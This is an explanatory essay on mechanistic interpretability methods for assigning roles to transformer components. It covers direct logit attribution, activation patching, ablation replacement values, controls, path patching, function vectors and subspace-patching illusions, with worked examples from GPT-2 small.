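# Isolated interventions and aggregate contribution as ways of assigning roles to components of neural networks

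## Components, roles and the two ways of assigning them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by the operations of its parts. Researchers have made many claims about the components of language models, which are parts that can be studied separately. They have claimed, for example, that one attention head copies names and that another lowers the score of words that have already appeared. Each such claim assigns the component a role.

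Researchers assign roles in two main ways. In an isolated intervention, they change one component or its input under chosen conditions and record the result. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often infer roles this way. To measure aggregate contribution, researchers leave the model unchanged and add up or average the component's effect on the output over a large set of inputs. The two methods sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same component, and understanding why requires knowing how a language model assembles its output.

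### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. At every position, it gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for the whole vocabulary.

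Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is only meaningful relative to other logits. Researchers therefore either subtract the average logit or compare two candidates. If one token's logit is higher than another's by *d*, that token is e^*d* times as probable. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, unfinished sentences that name two people and stop just before naming the recipient of a gift. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to somebody, so the right continuation is "Mary". The right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

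Other results are in nats, the unit of a natural logarithm of probability. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so the loss is 0.69 nats if the probability was 50% and 3.0 nats if it was 5%. One nat of damage on a prompt means that the right answer has become about 2.7 times less probable.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one long vector for each token position, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. The two types of layer are MLP layers, which are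 made up of artificial neurons and work on each position separately, and attention layers, which consist of several attention heads working in parallel. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. The label L10H7 refers to head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero.

The additive structure makes it possible to speak of a component's contribution at all. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count as a component anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole layer down to a neuron. At the end, the model rescales the stream (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If one holds the scale at the value it took in that run, the logit of a token *t* is also a sum:

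logit(*t*) = *w*ₜ·*c*₁ + *w*ₜ·*c*₂ + … + *w*ₜ·*c*ₙ + a constant

Here *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the outputs of the components at that position, and *w*ₜ is the row of weights for the token. Each product is one component's direct contribution to the token's logit. Computing these products is called direct logit attribution. For a given run, the products add up to the logit that the model produced.

### The two parts of an attention head

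An attention head performs two operations that can be described separately. Its query-key part compares the current position with itself and earlier positions and gives each a weight. Researchers say the head "attends" to positions with high weight. Its output-value part determines what the head adds to the residual stream, based on the content of the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues point out that once these attention weights are fixed, an attended token's effect on the output depends only on that token, not on the position that receives the information.

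Induction heads illustrate both parts. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" later appears again. The query-key part of an induction head picks out the token that followed the earlier "Ada", and the output-value part raises that token's logit, so "Lovelace" becomes more likely. Elhage and colleagues found that such heads in small models work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together couldn't help.

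A description of a head can be right about one part and wrong about the other. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended, in a rhyming text, from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though there was no earlier "gleam" to match. The query-key part was matching a vowel sound at the end of a line, while the output-value part copied the attended token (here the line break), as in any induction head. Someone who had examined only what the head writes would have called it an ordinary copier and mispredicted when it acts.

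### What a role claim has to state

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hold that a description of a component's role can state what causes the component to activate or what happens after it activates, and preferably states both. A usable claim must also specify the operation that connects cause and effect, and the range of inputs over which the claim should hold. Published claims often leave readers to guess this range.

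*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually complete description of L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small.

- Inputs: earlier components are predicting a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
- Operation: the head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
- Effect: the head lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".
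- Range: the whole of the model's training distribution, which the researchers sampled through OpenWebText, an open copy of that kind of web text.

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains. They deleted everything the head does except the mechanism just described, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Then they compared this with the movement after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average. The mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the effect. The remainder is unexplained, and they say they cannot predict exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly. Even so, a broad sample of text on which the head mostly did something else would count against the claim.

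Most role claims are narrower, which is fine if the wording shows it. Wang and colleagues named three heads of GPT-2 small "name mover heads" because, on sentences built from 15 templates, these heads attend to the right name and raise its logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence about the output-value part of the heads, but it doesn't show how often they attend to names in other kinds of text, such as recipes or court judgments, because the calculation assumes perfect attention.

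What a component can do may differ from what it mostly does. One clean experiment can establish that a component is able to copy names. Showing that it mostly copies names requires a body of text in which one can measure what share of its activity is name-copying. Prompts written to elicit name-copying cannot provide that measurement, however many of them succeed. Knowing a component's main role does not replace the narrow experiment either. In the same sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output signaled that a name had occurred twice, a use that would have been hard to guess from their usual role of continuing repeated text.

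There may also be no tidy role to find. Williams and colleagues observe that heads and neurons often fail to map cleanly onto functions, and they doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. I find the practical side of this easier to accept than the philosophical one, but

 either way a claim about a head presupposes that the head is a sensible unit to describe, and that presupposition needs evidence too.

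### Two choices that are easy to confuse

The contrast between isolated interventions and aggregate contribution combines two separate choices, one of method and one of inputs. A researcher can intervene on a component or decompose the output of an unmodified run into contributions from components. Either method can be applied to prompts written for one task or to ordinary text, meaning a broad sample of the kind of text the model was trained on.

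*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) is a recent example of intervening on chosen prompts. The table lists it alongside an example of each of the other combinations.

| | Chosen prompts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervening** | Quirke sets the outputs of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to zero on clock-time arithmetic; the right answer loses 1.875 nats | McDougall and colleagues replace the output of L10H7 with its average on OpenWebText and record the change in loss |
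| **Decomposing** | Wang and colleagues measure how far each name mover head's output points towards the logit of either name | Rushing and Nanda average each head's direct contribution to the correct next token over a million tokens of the Pile, a large training dataset |

Disagreements can arise along either line. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) kept the inputs fixed and varied the method. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named person plays. They then measured the importance of every layer in two ways, by decomposing the model's output and by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The two measures disagreed in most layers, and the choice of text cannot explain why.

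Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used the same method throughout, removing either induction heads or "function vector" heads from 12 models. Function vector heads carry a compact encoding of a task that the prompt demonstrates by examples. On prompts with ten worked examples, removing them lowered accuracy a lot. Removing induction heads that were not also function vector heads lowered it little, and in models above a billion parameters no more than removing heads at random. On text from the Pile, the measure was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Induction heads mattered more for this in the larger models, though the difference shrank with scale. Because the experiment changed both the text and the measure, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the reversal. This is hard to avoid, because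 ordinary text has no task accuracy to measure.

An intervention on chosen prompts and an average contribution over ordinary text differ in both method and inputs, so if their results differ, we can't tell which is responsible. Changing the inputs alone often makes a difference. Luger and colleagues remark that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

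In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue that intervening on heads gives stronger evidence than observing them, and they cite experiments in which very different attention weights produced the same predictions. Their argument counts against inferring roles from visualizations of attention. It is a weaker objection to decomposing the output, because a component's direct contribution is one of the terms that sum to the logit. However, the decomposition omits the influence a component has through other components.

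Different interventions can support different claims. Quirke separates four findings that are easy to confuse: the model needs the component for a behaviour, the component's activity contains readable information about the task, restoring its original activity repairs the damage from removing it, and moving that activity into another prompt transfers the computation. In the heads that Quirke tested, the first three could hold without the last. Researchers who assign a role to a component should therefore state which test they used.

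### Direct, indirect and total effect

Three definitions that McGrath and colleagues borrow from the study of causation explain how two sound methods can give different numbers on the same prompt. All three concern a change to one component's output, such as replacing it with zero.

The *total effect* of changing a component's output is the resulting change in the logit when all later components are recomputed. The *direct effect* is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its output from the original run. The *indirect effect* is the change in the logit when the component keeps its original output but later components take the values they would have had if its output had been changed.

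Suppose the rest of the model gives the correct answer a logit of 5, and component A adds 2. A later component, B, responds to A's output by subtracting 1, so the logit in the normal run is 6.

- Remove A and hold B at −1. The logit is 4, a fall of 2, so A's direct contribution is 2.
- Remove A and let B respond. B now has nothing to respond to and subtracts nothing. The logit is 5, a fall of only 1, which is the total effect of the removal.
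- Keep A but give B the output it would have had without A, which is zero. The logit is 7, a rise of 1. A's indirect contribution, through B, is therefore −1.

The contributions add up, since 2 − 1 = 1. The same holds in a transformer as long as the final scale stays fixed, because the logit is a sum of component outputs. When normalisation rescales the stream after a component is removed, the contributions no longer add up exactly.

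A's contribution is 2 when measured by decomposing the output and 1 when measured by removing A. Both figures are correct. McGrath and colleagues describe an extreme version, which they call erasure, in which the later component cancels everything the earlier one adds. The earlier component's direct contribution can then be arbitrarily large even though removing it doesn't change the output. In the example, B subtracts 1 in every normal run. Later components may also change only after another component is removed, and this compensation creates a similar difference between the two figures.

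A component can also contribute little to the logits directly and still have a large effect when removed. An induction head depends on an earlier head that passes information about each token to the position after it. That earlier head may add almost nothing to any useful logit, yet removing it disables the induction head. Similarly, a component's output at one token position can reach the logits at a later position only through an attention head, so its direct effect on those logits is zero, however important it is. Ranking components by direct contribution alone would place both kinds of component near the bottom.

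An intervention doesn't always measure a head's total effect, though. Wang and colleagues designed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along selected routes through the model. If the selected route bypasses all other heads, the intervention leaves out any influence that passes through those heads. McDougall and colleagues blocked different routes out of L10H7 in a similar way and found that most of its effect on the loss went straight to the logits, so what this head writes directly to the output accounts for most of what the model would lose without it.

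## How to test a component by intervening on it

An intervention compares runs of a model that differ at one chosen place. The result depends on the component and on the researchers' choice of prompts, output measure, controls, and the value that replaces the component's output. Different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

### The behaviour and the pair of prompts

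The model should show the behaviour reliably, and the behaviour should be visible in a single next token. The gift sentences that Wang and colleagues used to study indirect object identification meet both conditions. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", for example, the right name is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

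Much of what the model computes on this sentence is unrelated to the choice between the names. Some components detect that the text is English, and others that a name should come next. Deleting a head's output disrupts every computation that uses it. To isolate the choice of name, researchers pair the original prompt, which they call clean, with a corrupted prompt that is as similar as possible but calls for a different answer. Comparing the two runs excludes whatever the model computes identically on both prompts. The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

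The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Inserting values from an Italian version of the sentence locates the components that hold the language of the text. Inserting values from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. Neither experiment finds components that treat both prompts alike, however important they are. The same reasoning applies to John and Mary:

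| Corrupted prompt | What has changed | What the comparison can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer is now John, the first name | The identity and the position of the right name |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer is now John, still the second name | The identity of the right name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The detection of a repeated name |
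| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | Nearly everything in the task that depends on the names |

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed that the heads a search finds can depend on which names are changed in the prompt. They tested the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they changed only the second "John", they found at most one of the three name mover heads. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the experiment found all three.

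### The three runs and the output measure

The basic procedure uses a pair of prompts and takes three runs. *PatchLens*, a 2026 adaptation of interpretability methods for non-experts, still teaches it in much the same form.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved clean value. All later components recompute.

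This is activation patching. To express its result, Zhang and Nanda use the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the clean prompt's right answer minus the logit of its wrong answer. They put the change on a scale set by the two unpatched runs:

normalised patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, where "John" is right. If patching a head raises the difference to −2.1, the effect is 1.4 / 7 = 0.2, so the head's clean output recovers a fifth of the behaviour. Values can fall below 0 when a head works against the right answer.

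On this scale, damage can look like recovery. If a patch damaged the model so badly that both names got the same logit, the logit difference would be 0 and the formula would give 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, the same score as half a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately, because a real recovery should raise the right one. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names also helps, because the model then starts with little preference between John and Mary, so damage that levels their logits barely raises the score.

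Measuring effects as changes in probability distorts the comparison between components. Components add to logits, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss heads that make the right answer less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head L11H10, which makes the right name less likely, scored −0.022 and went undetected. Using the logit difference in the same experiment revealed it.

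The logit difference also has the advantage on this task that it doesn't change when a head raises every name's logit equally. Accuracy changes only when a patch flips the answer, so it is a poor measure of partial contributions, though a reasonable final check on a whole set of components.

### The component and the position

A patch can cover the whole residual stream at one layer and position, one layer's output, one head or one neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and narrowing down. The token position matters as much as the component, because a head may do different things at different positions. In the sentence about the milk, the heads that detect the repeated name act at the second "John", while the name mover heads act at the last token. Patching a head at all positions can identify either kind, but it won't show at which position the head acts.

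Patching several layers together can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, both singly and in groups of three, five or ten neighbouring layers. The largest effect of patching a group was 1.4 to 1.75 times the largest sum of separate effects for the layers in a group. The effect of patching a group is evidence about the whole group and can't support a claim about its middle layer.

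### The replacement value

A researcher who has no matched prompt, or who wants to know what happens without a component, can replace its output with something uninformative. This is ablation. Four replacement values are common:

- **Zero:** the component adds nothing to the residual stream.
- **Mean:** the component always adds its average output over some set of prompts.
- **Resample:** the component adds its output from another prompt, drawn at random.
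- **Optimal:** the component always adds the one constant that harms the model's predictions least.

A head may never output zero in normal operation, and later components may depend on its usual level, so zero is not necessarily a neutral replacement. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used means instead. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over their own prompts would have kept anything true of all of them, including the fact that one name occurs twice. They computed a separate average for each sentence template so that the grammar at a given position stayed the same.

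Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that the replacement matters so much because ablation can hurt a model in two ways. It deletes the information that the component's output carried about the current input, which is the loss researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, so that later components treat the input as a different one or receive conflicting signals.

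Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a fixed replacement allows. For a component A and a set of prompts, it searches for the constant *a*\* that, when substituted for A's output, minimises the average loss between the model's predictions and those of the intact model. The search starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss, because resampling averages the loss over many constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

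The extra damage made up most of the total on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The table gives Li and Janson's figures for heads and MLP layers. The middle column shows the median component's damage under optimal ablation as a share of its damage under each of the other methods. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking obtained by patching in values from a matched prompt with different names.

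| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and mean ablation three times as much. Zero ablation also gave a quite different ranking of the components than the matched prompts did, so rescaling its results would not fix the problem.

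Optimal ablation has its own limitation, because the best constant can preserve anything that all the prompts have in common. If a head signals that a name occurs twice, and a name occurs twice in every prompt, a constant can supply that signal and the head will look unimportant. Optimal ablation measures how much the model depends on the variation in a component's output across that set of prompts.

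In a 2026 case, the role suggested for an attention head depended on whether its output was replaced with zero or with its mean. An independent researcher studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using a sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network that breaks the residual stream into many features. One feature became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. Setting the output of head L12H3 to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head drives the feature. Replacing the output with its mean raised the activity by 7%.

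The head may still affect the feature, because the mean came from the same prompts, all of which contained a repetition. If the head raises the feature by a similar amount on every prompt, the mean includes that increase and mean ablation preserves it. The two methods may therefore disagree because zero ablation caused abnormal behaviour or because mean ablation preserved the head's effect. Using a mean over text without repetitions would help distinguish these explanations. When the researcher ablated head L12H6, another feature in the same model fell by about 30% under both methods, which is stronger evidence of a link.

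More recent work matches the mean more carefully to the text being tested. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses an average over task prompts as the replacement when measuring performance on tasks with worked examples, and an average over natural text when measuring loss on web documents. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) repeats a ranking of GPT-2 small's heads with zeros, means, resampled values and random noise. The ranking based on removing one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, and the other two replacements gave scores in between. For replacements that involve chance, the paper uses the same draw on both sides of each comparison, so that a difference can't come from the draw.

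Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a matched prompt over ablation in most situations, and Li and Janson's figures support this where such a prompt exists. Often there is no matched prompt, especially for ordinary text. Researchers should then test a claim with at least two replacement values and state which text they used to compute the mean. A claim based on zero ablation alone should count as provisional.

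### Controls

Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so a drop in performance needs something to compare it with. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. For each circuit they also removed a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP layers, and defined

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

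If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. The components were selected on 1,000 prompts per task and accuracy was measured on 200 others, which guards against components that seemed important only on the prompts used to pick them.

Most of the circuits passed this test. A harder control was to remove the circuit of a different task. Across six tasks and five models, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. The gap was 5.4 points with a second method of selecting components, and 27 to 29 points for circuits made of single neurons. The heads and MLP layers were necessary for nearly every task, not just the one whose circuit they belonged to. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, and reached the same conclusions with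 mean ablation. MLP layers made up much of the overlap, so the result is weaker evidence about individual heads. Even so, before naming a head after a task, a researcher should check how removing it affects unrelated tasks.

Testing related roles requires another control. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most models, function vector heads scored at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the usual induction measure, so removing the top induction heads could also remove some function vector heads. When they removed one kind of head, they therefore spared the top 2% of the other kind. They also identified function vector heads on 26 tasks and tested the effect of removing them on 19 others.

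### Removing one part and restoring one part

In activation patching, a researcher can put a clean value into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, or a corrupted value into the clean run, which they call noising. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, as two toy circuits show. In both, parts A and B feed a part C, which produces the result. A and B are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. In the first circuit, C produces the result if either A or B is on, and in the second, only if both are.

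| | C = A or B | C = A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, nothing changed | On | On |
| Clean run, A switched off | On (no effect) | Off (result destroyed) |
| Corrupted run, nothing changed | Off | Off |
| Corrupted run, A switched on | On (result restored) | Off (no effect) |

Noising shows whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour. It misses both A and B in the "or" circuit, because either one can produce the behaviour without the other. Denoising shows whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, so it misses both components in the "and" circuit, where the behaviour needs A and B together. Researchers need to run both tests to find the components of both kinds of circuit.

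This makes a null result hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026) says that if putting a clean value into the other run leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. That would be wrong in the "and" circuit, where A carries relevant information but can't change the output without its partner. Changing components in pairs would reveal both circuits, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test.

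A positive result can also mislead. A component late in a chain receives what earlier components pass on, so restoring it can restore the behaviour even if the earlier components did the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron. Sufficiency also depends on what the two prompts share. For example, a patched head can switch the answer from John to Mary only because the rest of the model still predicts a name.

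Ablating a head and restoring its clean value can give different results about which layer matters most. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data and has three heads in each layer. For the head numbered 2, ablation did the most harm in layer 0, while restoring the clean value helped most in layer 6.

### Finding out what a component carries

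Showing that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behavior establishes that it matters, but not what role it plays. Patching can help identify the role if the researcher varies one property of the prompt at a time. Wang and colleagues did this with four heads that steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name. They suspected that these four heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To test this, they built prompts in which the name was original, unrelated or opposite, and the position was original or opposite. They then patched the four heads' outputs from these prompts into the original run.

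The resulting logit differences roughly followed a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each signal has the value 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and an unrelated name has the value 0. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal. Ablation would have shown that the four heads matter, but it could not have separated the effects of the two signals.

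*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) explicitly draws the same distinction in its experiments on a transformer that gives two-digit answers. One experiment blocks attention to one input digit, layer by layer, to find where the output positions need access to it. Another leaves the attention route open but replaces the values passing through it with values from a different problem. If the model then gives the other problem's answer, the route carries information that determines the answer.

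### Path patching

Activation patching lets every later component respond, so it can't distinguish a head that acts on the output from one that acts through another head. Path patching can. To test the route from a head to the output, Wang and colleagues use four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Do the same for a prompt with three unrelated names.
3. Run the original prompt again with the head under test set to its value from the second prompt and all other heads fixed at their original values. Record what arrives at the end of the residual stream.
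4. Run the original prompt once more, put the recorded state in place at the end, and read off the logits.

Changing three heads in this way (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) greatly reduced the logit difference, and these were labelled the name mover heads. Changing L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased it, which means that these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right name. McDougall and colleagues later described L10H7 as suppressing copied tokens in general.

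The receiver can also be a component inside the network. Wang and colleagues next used the name mover heads' queries, which help decide where those heads attend, as the receiver, and found the four steering heads. Tracing back another step, they found the heads that detect the repeated name. Each step shows where a head sits in the chain as well as how large its effect is.

"Direct" has a slightly looser meaning here than in the definition of direct effect, because MLP layers recompute in the third run and the result includes influence that passes through them. A head's score can therefore differ from its direct logit attribution even when both calculations are correct. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized the technique into a way of stating and testing claims about which routes through a model matter.

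Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's output and amplifies or dampens the effect. Changing A alters the output in both, but changing just the direct route from A to the output alters it only in the second.

### Inserting a head's output into a new prompt

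A much more demanding test of sufficiency is to move a component's output into a different kind of prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues did this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) for prompts that demonstrate a task by examples, such as pairs of antonyms.

They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated anything, and inserted one head's average at a time. A head's effect was

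effect = probability of the right answer with the average inserted − probability without it

They averaged this over tasks and selected the heads with the largest effects, ten in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task. They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model while it processed a new prompt.

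Given a single question and no examples, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right across six tasks, compared with 57.5% with the function vector. Averaging the whole residual stream at a layer, instead of the selected heads, gave only 9.5%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as *The word "x", means*, it raised the share of completions containing the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer with ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector triggers.

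Adding the vector in late layers had far less effect. If the vector contained the answers, adding it near the output should work well. The heads therefore seem to carry a signal about which task to perform, and later layers perform it. The evidence supports this role for the selected heads as a group, since the final test used their sum. It doesn't show how often a model depends on them in text that demonstrates no task, and inserting a vector can bring out abilities that the model doesn't otherwise use.

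### Artificial inputs and the weights

Researchers can sometimes test a hypothesis about a head just by changing the input. To find out whether a head continues repeated text, they give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads as heads that, on such sequences, both attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and increase that token's logit.

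The usual induction score measures only the attention. Yin and Steinhardt use 50 random tokens, *r*₁ to *r*₅₀, followed by the same 50 again. For each token in the second half, they take the attention weight that the head gives to the token after its first occurrence:

induction score = sum over *i* of the attention from the second *r*ᵢ to the first *r*ᵢ₊₁

They divide this by the head's total attention to get a score between 0 and 1, then average the score over 1,000 sequences. A score near 1 means the head attends almost only where an induction head should. The score doesn't measure what the head adds to the residual stream, so a separate test of copying is needed. Wang and colleagues ran both tests on two heads from their circuit, L5H5 and L6H9. Both heads were among the five with the highest attention scores and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

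A researcher can also read part of a component's role from the weights. In the copying test for name mover heads, the researcher takes the vector for a single name after the first MLP layer, multiplies it by the head's output-value matrix and then by the matrix that produces the logits, and checks which tokens have the highest logits. Reversing the sign tests for suppression instead. With the sign reversed, the name was among the top five tokens in 98% of cases for L10H7 and L11H10, compared with 12% for an average head.

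This kind of reading can cover a whole vocabulary without requiring us to choose sentences, but it suits only operations that depend on one token at a time. The query-key part of an induction head is poorly suited to it because that part relies on information from an earlier head, which a single token's own vector doesn't contain.

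## When an intervention shows an ability the model does not use

A successful intervention shows that changing a component can change the output, but not that the component has that effect when the model runs normally. The experiment may have activated a pathway that is normally inactive. The component may have a real ability that contributes little to the behaviour credited to it. Or a repair may have restored something much broader than the operation the researcher intended. Further experiments can usually detect each of these errors.

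### Opening an idle route

A component's output is a vector, and it can carry several pieces of information at once. In the sentences about John and Mary, for example, four heads pass on both a name and a position. To isolate one piece, researchers patch only along a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in the vector. If *v* is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

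patched output = output on B + (*v*·output on A − *v*·output on B) × *v*

Everything at right angles to *v* keeps its value from prompt B.

Suppose a component's output has only two coordinates. The first is 1 when some concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on every normal input, but later components would respond if it changed. On normal inputs, this component does not affect how the model handles the concept.

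Now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal, *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2). The source has the value 1/√2 along the diagonal and the target has −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × *v*, which is (1, 1). The result is (0, 1). The second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the component had been reporting the concept all along. Other patches have no such effect:

- Patching the first coordinate gives (1, 0), which later components can't distinguish from (−1, 0).
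- Patching the second coordinate changes nothing, because it is 0 on both prompts.
- Patching the whole output gives (1, 0) again.

The diagonal works because it takes the difference between the prompts from the unread coordinate and writes part of it into the idle one. The resulting vector, (0, 1), never occurs in a normal run.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and argued that it should be common in MLP layers. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on what the layer writes. Information passing through the residual stream can leave traces in those dimensions even if the layer does not use it. The layer can also write in directions that it does not normally use. An MLP layer between a head that sends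 a signal and a head that receives it is therefore likely to have both the traces and the unused directions that the effect requires.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the gift sentences. The four heads that signal the position of the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, and the name mover heads that use the signal come later. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues looked for a position signal there with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best produces the intended change in the answer. They ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8 and tested both directions on sentences with new names and templates.

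The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher average logit. The last column gives the share of sentences in which the model switched to the wrong name.

| What was patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
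| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the MLP layer, the unread part is the part of the activation that the layer's output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, the researchers used the part that does not affect the queries of the three name mover heads.

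In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the model normally uses the direction. In the MLP layer, patching one direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer slightly helped the right answer. Makelov and colleagues then replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. Random weights have learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction can't be evidence that the layer has learned something about them.

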